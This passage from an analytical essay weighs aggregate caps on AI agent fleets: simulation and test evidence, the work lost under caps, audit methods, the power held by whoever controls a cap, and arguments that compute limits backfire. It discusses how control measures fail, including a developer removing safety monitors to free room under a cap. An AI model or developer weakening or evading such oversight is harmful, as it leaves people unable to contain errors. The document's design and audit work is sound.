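Most of the evidence that a cap makes a burst of activity visible comes from simulation. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, the ledger rejected most orders during the price alert, which would be an obvious warning to anyone watching. No one knows how quickly real operators would respond or how often harmless bursts would raise the same alarm.

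The best-supported claim is that a cap limits damage from errors as well as from bad intentions, because a ledger can refuse a payment without knowing the agent's motive. Khan's catalogue contains 63 real overruns, and a spending limit could have contained many of them. Khan also tested a cap in Rig, a framework that companies use to build agents, on 40 tasks that would have cost about 7.3 cents in total. With a cap of 5 cents, the software completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. However, these incidents and tests concern the cost of running models and provide little evidence about damage in the outside world.

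### What a cap costs

Khan's test with Rig also shows that enforcing a cap can block work. The software rejected 18 tasks while almost a fifth of the budget remained unspent, because it reserved far more for each task than the task cost. When four agents shared the same 5-cent cap, one got 11 calls and another got only two, because the software handled requests in the order they arrived.

The auditor should therefore set a pass mark for useful work as well as for safety. Ma and colleagues' procedure accepts a repair only if the workflow keeps at least 95 percent of its previous usefulness. An organisation could apply the same standard on ordinary days and allow a lower pass mark during a burst. In the simulated purchasing fleet, even half the usual budget let through 93 percent of routine orders before the price alert, so most of the lost work came during and after the burst.

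False reassurance from a cap is harder to measure. After Ma and colleagues' repair stopped the excess payments, the cap held in all 20 new runs, but an AI auditor still reported problems in nine of them. The researchers classed five as related risks, three as operational failures and one as an unproven lead. A manager who checked only whether the cap held would have missed these reports.

An audit report should show both what the ledger charged and what the organisation lost, because a ledger that charges too little can hide losses. It should also list the harms that the cap doesn't count, so that nobody removes other safeguards because the cap passed its tests.

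The most serious drawback of a cap may be the power it gives to whoever controls it. That person or body decides how much everyone may do, who gets an exception and how much of the cap each type of action uses. Suppose an agency caps political messages by AI agents at 20 million a day during an election. Without raising the cap, it could favour one party by approving that party's exceptions within minutes and its opponents' after three days.

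Hackenburg and colleagues warn of a similar problem with persuasive AI. Even if all campaigns had equal access to the best models, the companies supplying them could favour one side by choosing which positions the models argue for. This is a prediction, not a result of their experiments. A company that supplied the models and controlled the cap would have two ways to influence the contest.

Removing the cap would not remove this power, because a developer can use an uncapped fleet as it likes. Giving outsiders control of the cap reduces the developer's power but transfers some of it to them, while a developer that controls the cap alone can break it. The safest arrangement divides control, so that one body sets the cap, another keeps the ledger and a third hears appeals. The cap should also apply to the agents of all three bodies.

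An auditor can also test this by submitting identical requests for exceptions under different names and comparing the answers and waiting times. The auditor should also try to raise the cap with one administrator's credentials. The attempt should fail without a second person's approval, and that administrator should not be able to delete the record of it.

### The argument that limits are themselves dangerous

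*Compute and size limits on AI are the actual danger*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that such limits could make AI more dangerous. It equates intelligence with abstraction, the ability to compress many observations into a few general patterns. Good abstractions are hard to build, so a system that can keep growing will store more patterns instead. A hard limit on size or computation would force it to find better abstractions.

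The post compares this to the human brain, whose growth is limited by the size of the skull and hips. Apes appear to be smarter than elephants despite their smaller brains. An AI under similar pressure might overcome the weaknesses of current models and learn to invent new rules, and its abilities could then rise rapidly and dangerously. The author calls the post "not very well researched" and its account of the brain a "just so story".

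The argument is weakest on whether a legal limit would add much pressure to make AI more efficient. Computing power is already expensive, and developers have made AI more efficient every year without a law requiring it. The post's example, California's vetoed SB 1047, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, not an absolute limit on model size.

Even if a limit did speed up better methods, the result would depend on whether the limit held. Suppose that without a limit, computing power and the efficiency of methods would each grow tenfold, so that AI could do 100 times as much. If a limit held computing power constant and pushed the gain in efficiency to twentyfold, AI could do only 20 times as much. If the limit then collapsed and computing power grew tenfold, AI could do 200 times as much, twice the figure without a limit. A limit that fails suddenly could therefore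 be worse than none, though these numbers are invented, and the author might reply that better abstraction is a change in kind that such a calculation can't capture.

The objection applies only partly to a cap on the total use of all copies. Such a cap doesn't restrict a model's size, but if it limits the number of instances, it gives the developer a reason to make each one more capable. A cap on spending or external actions gives the developer less reason to do this, because a more capable agent gets no larger budget. Someone who finds the post convincing should therefore prefer caps on spending and external actions to caps on the number of instances.

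*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* suggests that an ethical artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, may need more computing power than an unethical one because it also has to work out how to avoid harming others. A limit between the two amounts would permit only the unethical kind. A reader replied that a randomly created superintelligence would almost certainly be unethical, so a limit high enough to allow a superintelligence would already be fatal. The author concedes that nobody knows how much computing power either kind of AGI needs.

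An aggregate cap could encourage a developer to switch off monitors if they count toward the total. Under a cap of 20,000 instances, a developer running one monitor for every nine working agents would have 18,000 agents and 2,000 monitors. Replacing the monitors would let it run 2,000 more agents on paying work without exceeding the cap. The developer should therefore give monitors a separate allowance and set a minimum number for every 1,000 working agents.
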